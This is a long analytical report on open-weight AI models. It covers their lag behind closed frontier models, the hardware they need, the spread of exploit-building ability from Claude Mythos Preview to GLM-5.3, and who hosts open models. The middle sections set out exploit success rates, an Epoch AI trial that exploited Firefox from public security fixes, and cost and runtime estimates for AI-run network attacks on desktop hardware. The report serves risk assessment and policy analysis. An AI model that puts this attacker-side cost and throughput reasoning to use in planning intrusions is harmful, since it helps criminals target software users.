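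These scores are also for the model as Meta shipped it. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), one H100 is enough to train it further by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and eight can retrain the whole model. A group that cares about a single skill could rent those chips for a short time and then run the result on its own card. The resulting model might be much closer to the frontier in that skill than the index suggests.

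### Six to twelve months behind

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a top gaming card that then cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch compared small open-weight models with frontier models on four measures: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. The lag is the time until the first small model reaches a frontier model's score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a convenient example because small models overtook it on all four measures.

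| Measure | GPT-4o | First single-card model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 56 | 6½ months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 30 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 32 | 6½ months |
| MMLU-Pro | 74 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 74 | 8 months |
| LMArena | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, 1,363 | 10 months |

Small models took longer to catch up with OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Eight months later, they had passed it only on the Artificial Analysis index, though they were within two points of it on both question sets.

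Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the lag on benchmarks. The longest lag in the table is on LMArena, which has no fixed list of questions to train for. That fits the warning, but one frontier model is too little evidence to confirm it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, make a similar point about open models in general, noting that a developer can easily build training exercises that resemble a public test. Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own combined score, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

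The estimate has held up in 2026, at least on benchmarks. HyperAI's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* summarizes an April comparison in which Qwen 3.5 27B scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5 on its medium setting. GPT-5 was eight months old at the time and would have been harder to match at full effort.

Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index, so only scores from about the same date are much use for judging who is ahead. Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 39 in April and 30 in August, although the model had not changed.

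### Models have outgrown the cards

The largest open-weight models have been getting further from fitting on a single card. The next table gives their sizes at 4 bits. The figures for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open are actual sizes. The rest come from the formula for weights, which gives slightly low figures.

| Open-weight model | Released | Total parameters | Weights at 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards to hold them |
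|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | first half of 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 25 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 12 |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 975 billion | 488 GB | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,490 GB | 47 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 493 GB | 16 |

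From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, the largest model size grew about fourfold in 19 months. NVIDIA's top gaming card had 24 GB of memory in 2020 and 2022, and has had 32 GB since January 2025. Desktop computer memory grew faster for a while, with the Mac Studio's maximum rising from 128 GB in 2022 to 192 GB in 2023 and 512 GB in March 2025, but it has not increased since.

GLM-5.2 and Muse Spark Open show that not every developer is trying to build larger models. But gaming cards have not improved enough so far to fit the biggest open-weight model on one card, and the gap between model size and card memory is widening.

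The size needed for a given level of ability has moved the other way. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, cites a "densing law" published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The study behind it covered 51 open-weight models and five benchmarks, and found that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. As a formula:

time in months = 3.5 × log₂(size today ÷ size that fits)

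The law describes a past trend and can't continue for very long, because after five more years of halving, a model with about 200,000 parameters would be as capable as Qwen 3.8 27B is today.

### GLM-5.2 on a 32 GB card by late 2027

Ahmad Osman runs Osmantic, a company that helps people and businesses run AI on their own machines, so Osman has a commercial interest in the trend. At a conference in mid-2026, Osman predicted that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one 32 GB RTX 5090 within about 18 months, in late 2027, and called the estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 itself will never fit on that card.

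The densing law gives a somewhat earlier date. If the cache and everything else take 4 GB, the card has room for about 50 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each. Shrinking from 753 billion parameters to 50 billion takes 3.9 halvings, or 14 months.

That probably overstates the distance, because GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model with only 40 billion active parameters. By a common rule of thumb, such a model is equivalent to an ordinary one whose size is the geometric mean of the total and active parameter counts, here about 174 billion. Measured from that figure, the distance is less than two halvings, or about six months.

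It took two.

On August 17, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Alibaba's new model was one point behind GLM-5.2, with 28 times fewer parameters. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B, had stood at 38 a week earlier. At 4 bits, the new model takes around 15 GB, half of the card's memory.

A jump like that could mean that Alibaba tuned the model to the tests. In late October Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, which consists mostly of private datasets that developers can't easily train for. Qwen 3.8 27B fell to 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, and Muse Glimmer fell to 6, half the median for open-weight models of similar size, according to its *Muse Glimmer*.

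The fall in the small model's score proves little by itself, because the new tests are much harder for every model. GLM-5.2 solves 77.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 1.0% of those in version 4.1, which replaced it. Osman's forecast should be judged by whether the small model's score fell further than GLM-5.2's.

Artificial Analysis gives no version 5 total for GLM-5.2, but a partial one can be calculated. Raschka (2026) lists the weight of each test, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2* gives scores for tests that make up 60% of the index, which contribute about 15 points. GLM-5.2 would need to average 12% on the remaining coding and science tests to tie with Qwen 3.8 27B at 20. To lead by ten points, it would need 37%, which seems unlikely given its 1.0% on the other coding test. The sum is approximate because the index has had small revisions since Raschka listed the weights. The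 two models are probably still close, which gives little support to the suspicion of tuning.

GLM-5.2 also accepts a million tokens of context, compared with 256,000 for the Qwen model. The Qwen model writes so much that it takes 28.8 minutes per task on the new index, nearly twice the median for its class. Cloud providers ran it for these tests, perhaps at higher precision than would fit on a gaming card. The difference hardly matters if the model loses as little performance at 4 bits as Muse Glimmer did, but that isn't a safe assumption for half-hour tasks.

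Osman's forecast has therefore come true more than a year early by the usual measure, though some doubt remains about long and difficult work. Osman did not specify a measure, so a stricter verdict is impossible.

### Claude Fable 5 in 16 GB by early 2029

Saagar Pateder forecasts a more capable model on a smaller machine, with ability at the level of Claude Fable 5 in 16 GB of memory by early 2029. Many ordinary laptops and mid-range gaming cards have that much memory.

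With 2 GB set aside, 16 GB holds about 25 billion parameters at 4.5 bits. If Fable 5 is about as large as Kimi K3, as the outside estimate by Quilici and colleagues suggests, the forecast requires a 112-fold reduction in parameters, or 6.8 halvings. Fable 5 came out in mid-2026, which leaves about 32 months, so the parameter count would have to halve every 4.7 months. At the pace of the densing law, the reduction would take 24 months, until mid-2028.

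If single-card models trail the frontier by Epoch's 6 to 12 months, one of them should match Fable 5 on a 32 GB card even sooner, by mid-2027. Halving the memory would add three or four months. In August 2026, Fable 5 scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*, and Qwen 3.8 27B had already scored 52.

Both methods suggest a date before early 2029, but there are reasons to leave a margin. The densing law comes from short tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, while much of Fable 5's value lies in long professional work, where Muse Glimmer lost the most. The need to store facts may also limit how small a model can be. A 14 GB file can hold only so much specialist knowledge, however good the training, and a model that searches the web for the rest leaves traces that an offline model doesn't. A small model that matches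 Fable 5 on an index in 2027 could easily need another year or two to do the same work.

The frontier had moved by the time Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2. Z.ai already had a successor that scored 60, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 63. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the new index. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 36 for Muse Ember, a cheap model from Meta, well above the 20 of the best-known single-card model. As long as this lag lasts, someone with one card will be at a disadvantage when competing with the frontier, for instance when attacking software that defenders have checked with the newest models.

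Other dangers depend on a fixed level of ability. Guiding a novice through making a particular weapon, for example, doesn't get harder when better models appear. For a danger like that, the lag is the time between the first frontier model that can do the task and the first model that can do it on a gaming card. A lag of 6 to 12 months leaves little time to prepare.

The card can also be old. Osman still owns eight RTX 3090s, a model released in 2020. Together they once held a single copy of Llama 2 70B, and Osman says they can now run about 15 agents in parallel on Qwen 3.5 27B. Each card's 24 GB is enough for Muse Glimmer or a 4-bit Qwen 3.8 27B. Owners can benefit from the next small model without buying new hardware, so a limit on future sales would not stop these machines from becoming more capable as their owners download better weights.

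## From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3: a dangerous capability becomes downloadable

Better weights for the same hardware can also bring abilities that another developer has tried to hold back. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because it could build working attacks on software. Less than five months later, by about the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that did nearly as well in Anthropic's own comparison.

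### From April 7 to the end of August

Most large programs contain flaws. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants, and writing one used to take an expert days or weeks.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*) and describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Instead of selling access, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let selected defenders use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

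Open-weight models were still well behind. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Kimi K3 followed in July and did better. In CAISI's testing, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing an exploit.

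Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had let the model practice finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, while selected security partners got early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT license, which permits almost any use. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the release came around August 28, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

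In Anthropic's comparison, published on September 29, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference could easily be luck. If two equally capable models each made 410 independent attempts, their totals would differ by six or more over half the time.

Both models failed in about seven of every eight attempts, but an attacker loses little by failing. At GLM-5.3's rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one working exploit 73% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some targets are likely to resist every attempt.

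Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, so outside tests matter. CAISI had published its own assessment on September 17, and Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

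The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out complete multi-stage attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 simulated scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. It therefore nearly matches Mythos Preview only at building exploits, and Mythos Preview was almost five months old by then.

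### Four to seven months behind

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag more systematically, though for models that came before GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and uses two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what an unfamiliar program does. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually require more than ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

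The second kind simulates an attack on a whole network. In one exercise, the model must complete 32 steps in a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. No defenders respond to the intrusion, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a real company with good security would be harder to attack.

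AISI then compared GLM-5.2's release date with those of closed models that had performed about as well. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

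The lag has shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. But AISI warns that the measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

Epoch AI has a broader index that combines many benchmarks of general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier on it by an average of four months, compared with three in an Epoch AI estimate from October 2025. Individual models' scores are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But its uncertainty range runs from 148 to 159, and at the top of that range it would have had almost no lag.

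Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on a cyber-skills version of the index. The next table lists these estimates.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
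| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | best open models since January 2026 | closed frontier | 4 months on average |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| Anthropic, building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | under 5 months |

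The last two rows seem to conflict. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. This is probably because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for this particular kind of work, so it caught up there sooner than in cyber skills generally. An average lag can overstate how long a model will take to catch up on any single dangerous ability that its developer decides to train for.

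### The same size as its predecessor

GLM-5.3 is more dangerous than GLM-5.2 but no larger. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that both use the same base model of about 700 billion parameters, and that Z.ai attributes all of the gains to further training. Anyone with a machine that could run GLM-5.2 in June could therefore download GLM-5.3 and run it on the same machine.

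GLM-5.2 has 753 billion total and 40 billion active parameters. If GLM-5.3 has the same number, and engineers compress it as they did Muse Spark Open, the formula for weights gives these requirements:

| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Desktop computers that could hold them | Data-center server that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | 4 Mac Studios with 512 GB | 8 B300 chips |
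| 8 | at least 753 GB | 2 Mac Studios with 512 GB | 8 B200 chips |
| 4 | about 455 GB | 1 Mac Studio with 512 GB | 8 H100 chips |

Muse Spark Open's 4-bit weights were slightly too big for one 512 GB Mac Studio, but GLM-5.3's should leave about 57 GB free. A single $22,299 desktop computer would then be enough to run GLM-5.3, at half the price of the cheapest setup for Muse Spark Open. The Mac's bandwidth allows up to 50 tokens per second, though the actual speed would be lower.

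*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a much smaller size, 320 billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with a shared base model, and the number may belong to GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version. If so, Flash would need about 193 GB of memory at 4 bits and would fit on one 256 GB Mac Studio (around $10,800) or seven RTX 5090 gaming cards.

The smaller version can build exploits too. In Anthropic's tests, it produced a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to a September 2026 report by Le Fil IA. This detail should be treated with some caution because Le Fil IA is an automated news digest.

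### 100 million tokens on a desktop

Being able to load a model is only useful if it then works fast enough. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per simulated attack gives a rough idea of how much work is involved, and two speeds from earlier sections show how long it might take:

100,000,000 tokens ÷ 36 tokens per second ≈ 32 days

100,000,000 tokens ÷ 22,300 tokens per second ≈ 75 minutes

Four linked Mac Studios reached the first speed with Muse Spark Open, and one server with eight H100 chips reached the second with DeepSeek's model. Both results are rough, and the true difference for a single attack is far smaller than the 600-fold ratio implies.

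The server's 22,300 tokens per second is a total for about 2,000 simultaneous requests. Each request got only about 11 tokens per second, so a single attack that had to write 100 million tokens one after another would take 106 days on that server, longer than on the Macs. But the server could work on 2,000 attacks in parallel and finish the equivalent of one every 75 minutes.

Neither machine ran the models that AISI tested. This probably matters least, because GLM-5.2, Muse Spark Open and DeepSeek's model all use about 40 billion parameters per token.

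A bigger problem is that most of the 100 million tokens are almost certainly input, sent again at every turn, as with coding agents. Prices support this. AISI estimates that a full run with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.19, or about 1.2 cents per million tokens. The lowest cost SemiAnalysis measured for generating output on a rack, with a smaller DeepSeek model, was about 4 cents per million. DeepSeek could hardly charge so little unless most of the tokens were input that its servers had already processed.

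The writing time on the four Macs shrinks accordingly:

| Share of the 100 million tokens that the model writes | Writing time at 36 tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32 days |
| 10% | 3.2 days |
| 5% | 1.6 days |
| 0.55%, as in the coding-agent benchmark | 4.3 hours |

The last row uses the benchmark's typical 150 tokens of output for 27,000 of input. An attacking agent may well reason at greater length, so an output share of 5 or 10% seems a safer guess. Reading the input adds little time if the software keeps its cache. Rereading everything would take roughly another day at the cluster reading speed assumed earlier, and somewhat longer with attention included.

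Small clusters can also process requests in batches. The earlier estimate for four Macs was at most 490 tokens per second across 32 simultaneous requests. Batching wouldn't speed up any one attack, but it would let the owner attempt several at once.

A few days is therefore a more realistic estimate than a month. The human expert in AISI's comparison would need 20 hours, or two and a half working days, so the desktop cluster would be about as fast as one skilled person. It can also run around the clock, and its owner can buy another. But more time would not have helped GLM-5.2, which got stuck about a third of the way through.

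### Epoch AI's trial on Firefox

A trial on real software needed considerably more computing. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how a team at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser in an isolated environment. The team tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker and gave the model only information that was public when each version came out. The team succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. In each case, visiting a prepared web page was enough to expose files on the visitor's computer.

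Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Setting up the environment and running preliminary tests brought the total above $100,000, though an attacker who learned from published work might spend less.

The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. An attack built from these fixes loses much of its value once the update arrives, and Firefox now ships updates every week, so speed matters much more here than in AISI's exercise.

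At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, $46 per 100 million tokens, $1,000 buys about 2.2 billion tokens. If GLM-5.3 costs about the same and 5% of those tokens are output, it has to generate 109 million. One agent on the four Macs would need five weeks, and the fix would have reached users long before then. With 32 agents working in parallel, generating the output would take at least two and a half days, plus the time for reading. Not every attack can be divided into parallel parts, either. A data-center server would have much less trouble meeting the deadline. Larger hardware therefore still gives an advantage in attacks like this, even though the weights fit on one desktop.

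The team spent about as much on Chrome and failed, which seems inconsistent with the Flash version's $20.40 attack. The two tests probably differed in how much of the browser's protection the attack had to overcome, or in whether the model started from a known flaw. Ament and colleagues don't consider their failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

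### Has the release done harm?

In April, several people predicted serious damage if models like Mythos Preview spread. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of these warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

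Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had argued on October 6 that these warnings were wrong. GLM-5.3 had the ability they described, he wrote, and its weights had been public for over a month, but little had visibly changed. He wrote that even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden break. Blanco also notes that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by that date.

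This is decent evidence against an immediate collapse, because people would have noticed one whatever the cause. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime. A victim may discover a break-in without being able to tell from the attack code which model wrote it, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with any provider. Five or six weeks is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to catch up.

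Saxe had already suggested looking for a different kind of harm in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, which argues that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any one task, so private agents that help with many tasks could change it more than a brilliant exploit writer would. If so, the damage would be a rise in ordinary crime rather than a spectacular attack, and it would take a while to show up in statistics.

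A rush of disclosures followed, which some called "Black October", revealing critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab. On October 30, Lambert revisited the argument and still largely stood by it, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. Lambert also pointed to the Firefox trial as a reason for calm, because an attacker with a working exploit still has to get people to visit the page.

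The October disclosures don't settle the dispute, because defenders who search harder also report more flaws, and they have had closed models to search with since April. Reporting and fixing a flaw leaves attackers one fewer to exploit, provided users install the update in time.

Open models also help defenders. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen report. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The same article raises the objection that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

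Anthropic's claim in September was narrower than the warnings from April. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and they acknowledge that it also helps defenders. Lambert could accept both statements. The remaining dispute is whether the people who maintain the world's software can keep up, and two months of data is not enough to settle that.

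### What closed weights can buy

Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a 143-day head start over GLM-5.3. Even perfect security for Mythos Preview's weights would not have extended that lead, because Z.ai trained its own model. Once GLM-5.3 was public, its safeguards offered little protection because anyone could download and modify its weights.

Four to seven months is long enough to fix many flaws in a browser or an operating system. It is very short for replacing old hospital equipment, and even shorter for passing a law or negotiating a treaty. A government that begins to act when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability will probably finish after a downloadable model has it too. Effective rules would have to be in force before that model's release and cover every developer that can catch up within a few months and might publish its weights.

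The Next Web reports that the White House's current voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently not open ones. Reviewing closed models still helps forecast what open models will be able to do a few months later.

The lag also depends on developers' decisions, which could change. Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 closed, and its two-week delay suggests that it took the risk seriously. But one developer willing to release a model's weights is enough to end a head start. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Ament and colleagues cite early benchmarks that suggest it may be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

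Once a model is published, the remaining obstacle is hardware. GLM-5.3 runs on one desktop computer that costs roughly $22,000. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a single gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, which would put an ability like Mythos Preview's on such a card between October 2026 and April 2027. The ability could arrive later, because the estimate rests on general benchmarks and small models do worst on long tasks. It could also arrive near the early end of the range if someone trains a small model specifically to build exploits, as Z.ai did with a large one.

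## Who actually runs open-weight models

Most of the measurable use of open-weight models happens in data centers, even though GLM-5.3 should fit on one desktop computer and Muse Spark Open runs on two. Customers send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model, much as they would with a closed model. The main difference is that many companies can offer the same open-weight model.

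### Hosts and licences

When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it listed seven services that offered the model ready to use: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. OpenRouter is a broker that passes each request to a host, and the other six run models on data-center hardware. Anyone could also get the weights from Hugging Face or from the model catalogs of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers who choose the model from a cloud catalog usually run it on chips they rent in that company's data centers.

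A company that hosts a model and sells its answers handles the text of every request. A company that only rents out chips knows who the customer is and how long the chips have been busy, but it normally doesn't read the output of the customer's own copy of the model.

The licence for Meta's Muse Spark Open affects hosts far more than private users. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. A bank with billions in revenue could therefore run the model for its own staff without such an agreement, while a mid-sized cloud company would need one to sell access to it.

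Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a similar clause, according to IntuitionLabs. The clause counts the combined revenue of the host and its affiliates, and it exempts internal use and use through hosts Moonshot has certified.

Meta also bans military and critical infrastructure uses and requires products built on the model to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. These terms give Meta some control over companies that sell openly and can be sued, but little over someone who downloads the weights and uses them without telling anyone.

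### Counting tokens

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, input and output combined. Chinese models processed at least 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week that ended on November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In early December, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first and second in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with 77.8 trillion and 13 trillion tokens in a week. GLM-5.3 Flash ranked third with 12.6 trillion.

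Open-weight models have quickly taken most of this market. Tunguz, an investor, put their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1% in June. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Hugging Face post, gives 71.7% in November, up from 26.8% a year earlier. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that open-weight models also passed half of all tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a competing service, for the first time in August, with 56%.

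SnipVote reports that open-weight models cost about a quarter as much as closed ones on average. If both handle a similar mix of input and output, open-weight models' 71.7% share of tokens amounts to only about 39% of spending.

Traffic through these brokers is also a poor sample of worldwide use. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic can go straight to the developer, while someone who wants an open-weight model has to choose among hosts and so has more use for a broker. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimated in February that OpenRouter handled only 1 to 2% of the world's tokens. That estimate is probably out of date. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) finds that between a week in January and one in November, spending rose 7.6-fold while the average price per token fell by 83%. OpenRouter's share may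 have risen considerably, but much of the growth came from very cheap tokens.

Nobody has a good figure for the whole open-weight market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Lambert relies mainly on OpenRouter and on three hosting startups (Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI). Amazon and Microsoft probably host a lot of open-weight models too, but Lambert has not seen them break down usage by type of model.

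A larger problem is that the brokers' figures show which model produced a token but not where it ran. Nearly all the open-weight tokens they count presumably come from data centers, though a rising share for these models could easily be mistaken for a move to private hardware. Someone who runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a desktop sends nothing through OpenRouter, so they don't appear in its figures.

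### Why downloads don't measure use

Download counts may not fill this gap. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned Global Times, cites Hugging Face figures for the previous six months: 3 billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models, 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's.

Three billion downloads in six months is more than 16 million a day, and few of them can be people starting to use a new model. Automated tests may download the same small model every time a programmer changes a line of code, and rented servers often download a fresh copy whenever they start. Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once, copy it to a thousand machines and answer millions of requests a day.

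Adaptations give a slightly better idea of what developers build on, because each one takes some work to make. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. But many adapted models get little use, and the estimate doesn't show where any of them run.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

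Case studies are more informative about where inference runs. On November 20, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had obtained documents and briefings from three of these companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

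Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on a US-based service provider's infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.

These 330,000 daily jobs probably need little hardware. If each requires reading 5,000 tokens and writing 300, the average load is about 19,000 input tokens and 1,100 output tokens per second. In LMSYS's tests with DeepSeek's model, one H100 server in a larger installation read 52,300 tokens per second and another wrote 22,300. Three such servers would have enough capacity even if the busiest hour brought five times the average load. If these assumptions are roughly right, Airbnb could run all of this from a small server room, but it pays a provider instead.

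DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It could replace most of them almost immediately, though one that is part of a larger system might take six months. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

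Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models. The lawmakers also point out that a company can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. If regulators can lose track of a model inside a well-known American company with little to hide, they have little chance of tracking copies that pass between people who want to conceal them.

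The chairmen want to reduce American reliance on Chinese AI, and they picked three companies already known or suspected to use it. Their examples are good evidence of how such companies work but can't show how common the practice is.

### A Mac Studio every second

Closed services still have a far larger audience. OpenAI reports more than a billion users for ChatGPT, and Google reports more than a billion for the Gemini app. The main models behind these services run in data centers the developers own or rent.

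Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Their quarterly spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. The 2026 total would be about $24,000 per second, slightly more than the price of a 512 GB Mac Studio, which could hold GLM-5.3.

This money pays for training, buildings and ordinary cloud services as well as inference. Still, private buyers of desktop computers are unlikely to add capacity nearly this fast, so data centers' share of inference will probably stay very high for years.

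Demand may be growing faster than this investment can satisfy. Epoch AI researchers Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If hosts start to ration access or raise prices, more people will have a reason to buy their own machines. Falling prices on OpenRouter don't suggest a shortage yet, though they are falling partly because customers are switching to cheaper models.

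### Price, reliability and privacy

Companies choose open-weight models largely because they are cheap and good enough. An April letter from the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Qwen "fast and cheap". DoorDash's technology chief said that a Moonshot model offered better quality at a lower cost, and the startup Lindy replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's, according to Fortune (2026).

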